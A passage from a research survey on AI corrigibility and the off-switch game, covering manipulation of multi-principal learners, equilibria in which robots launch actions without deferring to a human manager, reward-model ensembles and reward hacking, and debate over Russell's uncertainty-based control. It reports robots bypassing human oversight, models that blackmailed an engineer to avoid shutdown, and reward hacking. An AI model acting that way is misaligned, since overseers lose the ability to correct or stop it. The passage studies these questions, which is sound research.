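*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard this is to avoid. In its model, several people demonstrate what they want, and a robot then acts to maximize a combination of their rewards, such as the sum. The robot's method is called straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting implies that, if people care much less about their demonstrations than about what the robot does afterwards, a straightforward method without randomness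 must either restrict the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person choose. Straightforward methods that use randomness are little more than lotteries over such methods.

A single off switch falls under the two-outcome exception. If the robot's proposal is fixed and people decide only whether it goes ahead, nobody gains by voting against the outcome they prefer, whether switching the robot off takes one press, two or a majority. People may again gain by misrepresenting their preferences if the robot asks how strongly they feel or uses their behaviour to choose what to propose.

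A common way to learn from several people is to pool their demonstrations and find a reward function whose best behaviour matches the average. Suppose a robot sets an office thermostat this way, and Alice wants 22 degrees while Bob demonstrates 18. If Alice demonstrates 22, she gets 20, but if she demonstrates 26, she gets 22. In general, one of $N$ demonstrators can get her target by demonstrating $N$ times that target minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly even in problems with many steps, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent manipulation. The paper compares such manipulation to what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist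 comments in less than a day, partly by sending it extreme ones.

### Making people live with their demonstrations

Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn from choices that matter to the people who make them. Suppose Alice chooses a drink for herself on each of several mornings, and then the robot chooses one drink for everybody. Alice loses 0.2 each time she pretends to prefer tea to coffee, and she can gain at most 0.6 from the robot's choice. If the robot takes the drink she chose most often as her favourite, she has to pretend on at least half the mornings to mislead it. With more than six mornings, she would lose more than she could gain. The robot can then count each person's favourite as a vote without giving anyone a reason to lie.

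Even a single choice with real consequences helps. Take three people voting among three options, with ties broken at random. Let a voter's utilities be $u_1 \ge u_2 \ge u_3$, adding up to 1. If the other two vote for her second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 1/3 to her, while voting for her second choice secures $u_2$. She therefore has a reason to vote dishonestly whenever $u_2$ exceeds 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible utilities. If she also receives the option she votes for, and this matters as much to her as the group's result, she lies only if

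$$2u_2 > u_1 + \tfrac13,$$

which Fickinger and colleagues calculate is true for only a ninth.

Even when people choose honestly, the robot may learn too little about their preferences. If Alice always picks coffee and Bob always picks cocoa, the robot never finds out that tea has the highest total value. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, even perfectly rational ones, the loss from this ignorance can keep growing as long as the robot acts. They propose that the robot hand control to each person in turn and carry out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. To keep receiving rewards, people must reveal their second choices, then their third, and so on. The robot then picks an option at random, giving higher-ranked options better odds.

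This procedure has only a weak guarantee. With $M$ options, the best possible total could exceed the robot's average total by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$, which is about 21 for 100 options. The honesty results also require people's own choices to matter enough compared with what the robot does later. This is plausible for colleagues who train a shared tool as they work, but much less plausible for a machine that learns briefly and then acts on everyone's behalf for years.

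### Robots that would defer alone

Adding a second robot can undermine deference even if both serve the same person. Edmund Dable-Heath and colleagues studied two special cases in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), including a contest between an attacking robot and a defending one. Agrawal and colleagues developed a more general model.

In their model, each robot can act, defer or switch off, and all choose at the same time. The true payoff is the same for everyone, but the robots may have different beliefs about it. If any robot defers, a noisily rational human who knows the true payoffs chooses among the combinations of actions still open to her. The researchers look for Nash equilibria, in which no robot can do better by changing only its own choice. They call a group corrigible if deferring together is an equilibrium and no robot in any equilibrium strictly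 prefers another move to deferring.

Their main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by its own robot. A marketing manager can stop any campaign whose robot defers. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the payoff is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each would be worth alone. Each robot thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager's error parameter $\beta$ is 1. Each cell gives the expected payoff under robot 1's beliefs, then under robot 2's.

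| | Robot 2 acts | Robot 2 defers | Robot 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Robot 1 defers | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Robot 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other robot is off, each robot defers, because its expected payoff is 0.49 from deferring and 0.48 from launching without asking. When both are running, deferring together isn't stable, because robot 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without asking, and robot 2 then does better to launch too. In the only equilibrium, both launch without asking, although both expect a lower payoff than if they deferred together. They do this because the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign if either robot deferred.

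### When deference survives company

To see what changed, suppose robot 2 acts and robot 1 defers. The manager then chooses between running both campaigns and running only the second. Let $f$ be the payoff from running both. Subtracting $u_2$ from each option doesn't affect her choice, and it leaves an ordinary off-switch game in which robot 1's action is worth

$$z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2.$$

Robot 1 defers if its beliefs about $z$ meet the condition for a robot on its own, a rule Agrawal and colleagues call the marginal contribution principle. For bell-curve beliefs, the mean of $z$ must be no further from zero than the variance divided by $2\beta$. In the example, $z = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$ has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean exceeds the limit of 0.16, so robot 1 acts.

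On its own, robot 1 would defer to a manager with a $\beta$ of up to about 1.04. If robot 2 acts, the limit falls to about 0.42. Robot 1 stops deferring above these limits because the manager makes mistakes, and the second robot makes those mistakes matter more. With a perfectly rational manager, the problem disappears, because she picks the best combination available and deferring leaves her every option that acting or switching off would. The paper states this for robots that are also certain of the payoffs, but it holds for every possible set of payoffs, so it holds whatever the robots believe.

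If the payoffs simply add up, $z$ equals $u_1$ and the other robot makes no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group with additive payoffs is corrigible exactly when each robot is corrigible alone, however many robots there are and whatever their beliefs. They call this result "knife-edge" because slight departures from additivity can break it. For example, suppose running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, and both robots believe each campaign is worth 0.4 on average, again with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of $z$ is then 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so if one robot acts, the other does too, even though the robots agree. If they had expected 0.1 from each campaign, the bonus would have had to exceed 0.4 to have this effect, so a small departure changes the behavior only of robots that were already close to bypassing the manager.

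Agrawal and colleagues suggest that letting robots move in turn might help. Given the payoffs in their advertising example, the order matters. If robot 1 visibly commits first, it defers, because robot 2 then does best to defer too, and robot 1 prefers that outcome to any other it could bring about. If robot 2 has to commit first, it expects robot 1 to respond to deference by acting, so robot 2 acts and robot 1 then does the same.

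An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example with two humans as well as two robots. Two nations' AI systems detect a threat to the undersea cable network. Each nation gets 6 if both systems defer and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Deferring together and acting together are both equilibria, so each system's choice depends on what it expects of the other. A system does better by acting if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. In this example, moving in turn leads both systems to defer whichever goes first, because once one has visibly deferred, the other's nation gets 6 if its system defers too and 4 if it acts.

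## Can trained neural networks represent uncertainty about their objective?

The designer of an off-switch game specifies the robot's initial probabilities over what people want. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The off-switch theorem applies to such a network only if it maintains several hypotheses about what its user wants, revises them in light of what she does, and uses them to choose its actions while it is running.

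### Where standard training loses the doubt

Developers usually adapt language models to human wishes by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to score answers. If two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the second with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)})$, the same curve that describes the noisily rational human. Developers fit the reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for departing too far from its initial behavior.

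Uncertainty about the objective is first lost when a developer trains only one reward model, because the developer can't see where other, similarly accurate models would disagree with it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task, and the models' accuracy on new comparisons typically differed by about a percentage point or less. Yet two models that started from different base networks gave their highest scores to different answers, out of the same 16, more than half the time.

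A single score also can't distinguish disagreement among raters from a weak preference they all share. If 60% of raters want coffee and 40% want tea, the reward model scores coffee higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. It would learn the same gap from raters who all slightly preferred coffee and sometimes chose carelessly.

Suppose the raters also judge a third reply, "Coffee or tea?", and each ranks her own favorite drink first, the question second and the other drink last. Coffee beats the question by 60% to 40%, so coffee gets the highest score and the language model learns to make coffee without asking. With the payoffs from the kitchen example, making coffee without asking is worth 2.8 on average, while asking first is worth 6. The raters compare single replies, so they never see what the question would have led to. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about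 RLHF in *AssistanceZero*, where they say they think it discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions or hedging.

The user gets a trained network with fixed weights. It can still respond to what she writes, because the conversation is its input. But its training did little to encourage it to track its uncertainty about her.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt by the off-switch group to keep a robot uncertain about its objective. It proposes that the robot treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants. She chose that function with particular situations in mind, so it is informative only about those.

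Suppose she tests a delivery robot on maps of grass and dirt, and its written reward doesn't mention lava. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote down, $w$ her true ones, and $\phi$ the features of the robot's route. The robot assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, E[w\cdot\phi]},$$

where the expectation is over the routes that $\tilde w$ would produce on the test maps. (Here a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer.) A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it fit the written reward equally well, because there was no lava on those maps. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay as uncertain as its prior.

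The test used small grid maps where 5% of the cells were lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took its reward literally drove into lava more often than one that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, even when neither had a sensor for lava. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

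The robot avoided lava by planning for the worst reward function in a sample from its posterior. Maximizing expected reward would have ignored its uncertainty, because it expected to learn nothing more. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including, in the researchers' example, a giant pot of gold. If crossing an unknown strip of ground is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 compared with walking round it, the cautious robot walks round and gets 0. A robot that asked a rational human first could expect 5, because it would cross only if the strip was worth 10.

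*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) predicted that follow-up questions to the designer would be the key to using the posterior over reward functions well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) continued this work. It requires only that the robot has a prior and can roughly compute the posterior, but these requirements are hard for a large network to meet. The 2017 method had to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considered, and it assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features.

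### Several reward models instead of one

A less compute-intensive way to represent uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five models at a time. In some sets, the models shared a base network and differed only in the random numbers used in the final stage of training. In others, each model started from a separately trained base network.

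In one test, a language model wrote many summaries of a Reddit post, and reward models picked the best. A larger reward model rated the pick above an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time when a single model chose it, 87.3% when an ensemble of five models with a shared base did, and 90% when the five had separate bases. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons, so it might have shared the smaller models' errors, but a different language model used as a judge also favoured the ensembles' picks.

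When the researchers trained language models against the ensembles, however, they found faults that all five members rewarded. About half of a chatbot's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles show uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers but poorly far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization pushes the language model into those regions.

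Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error matters. If $J$ reward models each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6 of its original value, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. An ensemble of $J$ models with correlation $\rho$ is as good as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same question.

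Disagreement among models can't reveal the part of their error that they share. If five models all score an answer at 8, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth −2 and all five may be 10 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone has to check the answer against an outside source to tell which is true.

A robot that used such an ensemble to decide whether to defer would underestimate its incentive to do so. Suppose its models put an action's value at 1 on average, with a spread of 0.25, but share an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot treats the spread as its whole uncertainty, it calculates an incentive to defer of 0.000002. With a rational human, the correct figure is about 0.09.

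Afrin and Shihab also report a 2022 result by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people worked no better than choosing at random. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators at first got better at school mathematics problems. With more training, its reward kept rising but its accuracy fell, as had happened with a single evaluator.

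### Bayesian reward models

Bayesian methods aim to produce a proper posterior over reward functions. The most common is the Laplace approximation, which finds the best-fitting weights and places a bell curve around them. The curve is narrower in directions where a small change to the weights would worsen the fit more. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies this method to a small set of added weights and uses the resulting reward model to pick the best of several answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to about 512 weights at the end of a frozen network, then uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons people judge next.

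A bell curve around one solution covers reward functions close to that solution. If people's choices fit two quite different accounts of what they want, the curve usually covers one and misses the other. If the network underneath is frozen, the method is also limited to the features the network has already learned. It can give no weight to a preference that depends on something those features leave out, just as if the prior had given that preference zero probability.

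Most of this work also uses uncertainty only during training or to rank finished answers, so the assistant that talks to the user doesn't have that uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to what the theory requires, because its reward model infers a posterior from a few demonstrations supplied while the model is in use.

### Learning and acting at once

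In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2020, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Rohin Shah and colleagues traced the difficulty to the order in which a system learns and acts. In reward learning, the system first learns a reward function and then acts on it. In assistance, a single policy does both, so the system can choose an action partly for what it will learn.

Before the woman comes downstairs, a reward-learning kitchen robot has to choose between coffee and tea using the evidence it already has, but an assisting robot can boil water, which both drinks need, and wait to choose until it sees her.

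According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah's group also showed that an assistance game becomes a one-player problem once the designer fixes a model of how the human behaves. The human's goal is then a hidden fact about the world. In principle, a network can learn to solve such problems by trial and error, using the history of the human's actions as input. It doesn't need to contain an explicit list of goals, as long as it responds to that history as a robot with such a list would.

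### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house whose design only the person has seen. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

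PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then benefit from preventing the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One network predicts which action looks best, how much reward to expect, how likely each type of block is at each place in the finished house, and what the person will probably do next. A search then uses those predictions to simulate possible futures, and the network learns to imitate the actions the search selects.

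The method also needs a model of the human. Two simulated builders trained to maximize reward, one of which approximated the noisily rational human, predicted real people's actions badly and built far too fast. The researchers did better with a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. They compared the resulting assistant with one trained to copy a human expert helper, a method that resembles the first stage of RLHF.

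| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated human needed | Helpfulness rating by real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Copies an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. It therefore learned from correction while running, as the theory requires. In an earlier test, the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search and used the network alone, so training had evidently built the appropriate reactions to uncertainty into the weights.

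This is the best evidence that a neural network can act well under uncertainty about a goal drawn from an enormous set. But the researchers chose every practice house themselves, so they could show the network the true goal after each game and train its predictions on it, which nobody can do for human wishes in general.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how the method might extend to language models. The hidden goals would be written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then gain by asking questions whenever a task was too complicated to explain in a message or two, but it would also learn the judge's mistakes.

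### Saying "I'm unsure" and acting on it

A language model can output 60% confidence in its reading of a request and then act as if it were certain. If its choices follow from its uncertainty, they should change with the stakes even when its beliefs stay the same. The kitchen robot, at 60% for coffee, should ask a rational woman as long as asking reduces the payoff by less than 3.2. If an unwanted pot were worth −1 to her instead of −8, that limit would fall to 0.4. A system that had only learned to ask about ambiguous requests would ask in both cases.

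Language models' reports of uncertainty contain some information. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out from 24. They measured calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. The model's confidence, read from the probabilities it gave to its own actions, averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right. When they asked the model separately how likely each piece was, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.44 to 0.15.

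These stated beliefs became more uncertain as instructions became vaguer, as they should. For very detailed instructions, they were about as spread out as equal probabilities over 3.6 pieces, although the models made no mistakes. For vague instructions, the equivalent was 16 pieces, and the models were wrong 77% of the time. But adding similar-looking pieces barely changed the stated uncertainty, even though it raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. The models were better at recognizing that a description was vague than that it fitted two pieces.

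The models tested, which included GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, also seldom asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%. Even when they were most uncertain, the models usually placed a piece without asking.

This matters when a human can veto the model's actions. The same researchers showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle. People who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong placements. That fell to 36% when the message described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong placements, which the researchers had identified in advance. When the warnings were instead based on the model's own stated uncertainty, they could do more harm than good.

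*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found a similarly weak link in another picture-identification task. Models were only slightly less confident about the items they asked about than about the rest. When people answered their questions, the models' confidence rose but their accuracy mostly fell a little. (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues for a stronger link, but for factual questions with four possible answers, where the user's wishes aren't in doubt.)

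### Teaching models to ask

Telling a model to ask when unsure doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method uses one reward for how much the user's reply to a question raises the probability of the correct answer, and another for asking only when a request is ambiguous. *SpeakRL* (2025) also uses rewards to teach when and what to ask, and reports more completed tasks with shorter conversations. *CLAIM* (2026) treats disagreement between different language models' answers as a sign that a request is ambiguous, so it will miss any misreading the models share.

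A model trained in these ways may ask at the right moments without weighing the consequences of a mistake. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) addresses part of this problem by training a model to adjust to a stated penalty for asking.

REVOIR, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the off-switch calculation. It treats a conversation as an assistance game. A language model lists things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. The system then simulates the user's answer to a question under each possibility, updates the weights and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks the question only if the expected result, minus the burden on the user, is better than the expected result of acting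 at once.

On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than a system that always asked. When the user could easily correct an action afterwards, REVOIR often determined that a question would add nothing and acted without asking. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

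REVOIR's choices do follow from its stated uncertainty, because a program outside the network compares the two expected values. But a language model lists the possible meanings, weights them and estimates how good each action would be, so a meaning it never lists has no effect on the decision. A language model also simulated the users. In one version, the users could end the conversation, which is a little like having an off switch. The assistant had no way to prevent this, so the experiment couldn't test whether it would have tried.

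## Can uncertainty about objectives solve the problem of controlling AI?

The dispute about control concerns machines that, unlike REVOIR, could prevent people from stopping them. Russell thinks they should be built unsure of what people want. His critics doubt that this would keep people in control, and some doubt that uncertainty is the right reason for a machine to obey.

### Russell's case

Russell calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems" in a passage of *Human Compatible* that Neth quotes. He writes that we are in trouble if a machine won't let us switch it off, but that if it will, we may be able to control it in other ways too. On this view, the switch only has to keep other remedies available and doesn't have to make the machine beneficial.

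Russell argues against what he calls the standard model, in which a person specifies an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He restated the argument in an October 2026 interview, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said the standard model worked in laboratories because the machines there could do so little. If a robot can only drive around a building, the person who sends it to the lift can foresee most of what might happen. Giving an objective to a machine with wide powers in the real world is more like the wish of King Midas, who asked for exactly what he wanted and then saw his food, drink and family turn to gold.

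Russell also said he regrets introducing the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014. People take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he calls unattainable, or a process that ends before the machine goes to work. With a machine that remains unsure of what we want, nobody has to finish that process in advance. In an Estonian interview, ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, he applies the idea to chatbots that flatter their users. He suggests a framework in which the AI is never entirely certain of its objective and, when it lacks knowledge, follows the interests of humanity as a whole, not just those of one user.

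Russell does not present this as a way to fix existing language models. At a summit in New Delhi, covered in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he called training such models on huge amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and said that developers can't add safety afterwards. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* gives his reason, which is that the people who wrote the text wanted to stay alive, get rich and gain power, so a machine trained to imitate them is likely to acquire the same objectives. He cites as evidence experiments in which models that expected to be switched off blackmailed the engineer responsible.

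If Russell is right about this, his programme requires a different kind of machine from those companies now sell. The best working example of such a machine, AssistanceZero, builds houses in Minecraft. That is a serious practical objection to his programme, but it doesn't count against his claim about what a safe machine would look like.

### A switch for when the learning has failed

Critics associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accept that an uncertain robot can have a reason to defer, but they object to making the switch depend on the robot's reasoning about human values. Carey, whose research the institute supported, says a shutdown button is meant to work "in the event that all other assurances failed". By the time the operators press it, they have told the system to do something else, it has heard them and refused, and they think it is malfunctioning. But in the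 off-switch game, whether the system obeys the button depends entirely on the same beliefs that led it to refuse.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 robots have badly wrong beliefs about human values and ignore the off switch, as the robot with the sign error did. The switch then works only on the other 900, where it is least needed. A separate shutdown mechanism that fails 1% of the time, regardless of what the robot believes, would stop 99 of the 100 that ignore the switch.

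Supporters of Russell's approach can answer that most faults are less extreme than a sign error. A robot may be ignorant, or have a poor model that still gives the truth some probability, and in either case its uncertainty would lead it to accept correction. People would therefore need the last resort less often, even though uncertainty can't itself be the last resort.

A separate mechanism is also hard to keep independent of the robot's values. The small verified module that Carey wants is useful only if the robot has no incentive to get around it, and that depends on the robot's goals, which may themselves be wrong. Carey still thinks it feasible to describe a suitable robot within an assistance game, which suggests that designers could combine the two approaches.

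Russell also wants safeguards beyond uncertainty. He told ERR Novaator that nobody can pull the plug on a clever AI, so a working switch would need a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model can't crack, disable or delete by copying itself. He and Carey agree that people need a switch that works without the machine's cooperation, but they differ over how far uncertainty can remove the machine's motive to bypass it. Yudkowsky's argument about fully updated deference is a reason to expect that motive to return once the machine has learned what it can about human objectives.

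### Has the problem moved into the prior?

Russell's argument assumes that nobody can write down everything people want. Neth applies the same assumption to the robot's prior, which somebody also has to write down.

In the basic off-switch game, the robot defers to the human as long as it thinks the action could be either good or bad, so the details of its prior hardly matter. Those details become very important when the human's answer might be misleading.

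Take Russell's example of a machine with a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky orange. Suppose the plan is worth 10 if people can live with an orange sky, and that the machine's prior gives a 0.1% chance that they can't. The machine can ask first, but whichever way people really feel, their answer is misleading 2% of the time. Here is what happens as the prior changes how bad a hated orange sky would be:

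| Value of the plan if people hate the sky | Value of acting without asking | Machine defers if the error rate is below | At an error rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9.98 | 0.1% | Acts without asking |
| −100 | 9.89 | 1.0% | Acts without asking |
| −1,000 | 8.99 | 9.1% | Defers |

In all three rows, the machine is equally confident that people won't mind. Whether it asks depends on one number that the designer had to guess. Neth presumes that the right prior is as hard to specify as the right reward function.

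In this example, it is easier because the designer only needs to know whether a hated orange sky is more than about 20 times as bad as the plan is good. If she is unsure, she can exaggerate how bad it is. If the true figure is −10 and she writes −1,000, the machine asks unnecessarily, which lowers the average value from 9.98 to 9.79. A reward function, by contrast, has to be right about whichever plan the machine's search ranks highest, which may be one nobody has considered.

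But she can only exaggerate harms she has thought of. If the prior rules out people caring about the colour of the sky, the machine will treat every objection as misleading. The same oversight would spoil a reward function, so Neth's comparison is fair for such omissions.

The designer could add a catch-all to the prior, such as a 0.1% chance that any irreversible plan is terrible for reasons the machine can't identify. The machine would then ask about the orange sky even if she had never considered it. However, a machine that learns from experience would lower that probability each time an irreversible plan turned out well, and might stop asking before it reached a plan that really was terrible.

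### The dilemma for provable safety

Neth also argues that any proof that a machine always defers must assume something about how the machine reasons and what it can learn. Theorists can prove interesting theorems from strong assumptions, such as certainty of updating correctly and perfect access to human preferences, but real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more machines, but little can be proved from them.

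Neth also assumes, for the sake of argument, that it makes sense to describe AI systems as following decision rules. He points out that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility.

Nayebi's ordered objectives face the same dilemma, because they protect deference from human error only if the robot has learned them accurately for every possible situation.

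By Russell's own safety standard, relying on strong assumptions is risky. In New Delhi, according to Mint, he compared AI with European nuclear power plants, which must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year. If the assumptions of a theorem about deference hold, the theorem implies zero risk, so the entire risk comes from the chance that they don't. If a machine had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of violating an assumption and causing a catastrophe as a result, the risk would be 1,000 times what Russell's standard allows.

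Every engineering proof is conditional, though. A calculation that a bridge will stand assumes that the steel is as strong as its supplier claims, so engineers test the steel. A theorem about deference can be useful in the same way, because it shows which assumptions to test. Some results also give the conditions under which a robot defers, without proving that it always will. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, give the exact amount of human error at which a robot with a bell-curve belief stops deferring. Neth allows that some assumptions might be weak enough to cover nearly all plausible machines and strong enough to prove something useful, but he doubts that anyone can identify them while we know so little about future machines.

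This doubt is a weaker objection to Russell, who wants to choose the machine's design, than to someone who applies the theorems to a network that learned its reasoning in training. But even Russell can't design a machine that always updates correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable.

One could also settle for a robot that defers in almost every case rather than always. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, as with human extinction or, less drastically, a resource that a machine uses up. Neth also argues that people mislead others about their preferences so often that we have no good reason to expect failures to be extremely rare. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 momentous decisions, each with an independent 0.1% chance that it wrongly bypasses the people in charge. The chance that it does so at least once is 63%.

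### Evidence or authority?

A robot in the off-switch game obeys because it expects the human's decision to lead to a better result than its own. It treats her order as evidence about which action is best. One can object to this even if the robot's estimates are correct, because people usually think some decisions are theirs to make, whether or not they make them well.

Only one of the two reasons to obey remains when an order carries no new information. Suppose Alice has told Rob everything she thinks about the expensive hotel, and Rob has taken it all into account but still expects her to enjoy her stay. She then says, "I know, but don't book it." Rob has no reason to obey if it treats her words only as evidence, because it has already counted that evidence, but it has the same reason as before if it treats the booking as her decision.

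A robot that is unsure what Alice wants may also have reason not to defer to her when someone else knows more. For example, a company with years of data on her travel might predict her enjoyment better than she can. A robot looking for the best evidence would then rely on the company's prediction over hers, just as the kitchen robot did better by following a shopping list than by asking.

Russell can reply that people's preferences include a preference for running their own lives. Suppose being overruled by Rob is worth −12 to Alice. If her signal is wrong 5% of the time, booking after a "no" is worth about 11.1 to her on average before counting the −12, so Rob now obeys. The model can therefore represent her wish to decide. But Rob has to estimate how strong that wish is and weigh it against everything else. If the stakes were 100 times higher, overruling her would gain about 1,107, and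 Rob would do it despite the −12.

Treating her word as final has drawbacks too. In the hotel example, with the same 5% error rate, a Rob that always obeys is worth 38.45 to her, compared with 40 for a Rob that books without asking. She gives up 1.55, or about 4%, for the right to decide. Somebody also has to settle who holds this right, so that a robot doesn't obey a toddler or a thief. These drawbacks are smaller for an order to stop than for orders in general, since stopping by mistake is usually safer than continuing by mistake.

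A designer might have good reason, based on evidence, to build the robot that obeys regardless. Suppose she thinks there is some chance that Rob's prior is badly wrong, in which case whatever Rob proposes will be worth −100. Alice would still stop 95% of these proposals, so obedience would save 95 on average. If the chance of a bad prior is above about 1.6%, this saving outweighs the loss of 1.55 from obedience in the other cases, and the designer should make Rob obey.

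Russell could say that she should give Rob the same 1.6% doubt. Rob would then defer based on the evidence, without a separate rule about authority. That works if she can express her doubt as a possibility in Rob's prior, and if Rob doesn't wrongly learn to dismiss it. The argument for authority is strongest for the doubts she can't express that way, including doubt about whether she has programmed the updating correctly.

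### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, rejects the assumption behind everything so far, that a robot should serve human preferences. The paper argues that preferences don't capture the full content of human values, that some values can't be measured on a common scale, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards appropriate to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

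Duty could give an assistant a reason other than uncertainty to leave its off switch alone. A taxi driver stops when a passenger asks to get out, without first estimating whether she would be better off staying in the car, because stopping is part of the job. A standard for assistants could include a similar duty, which wouldn't weaken as the assistant learned more about its user.

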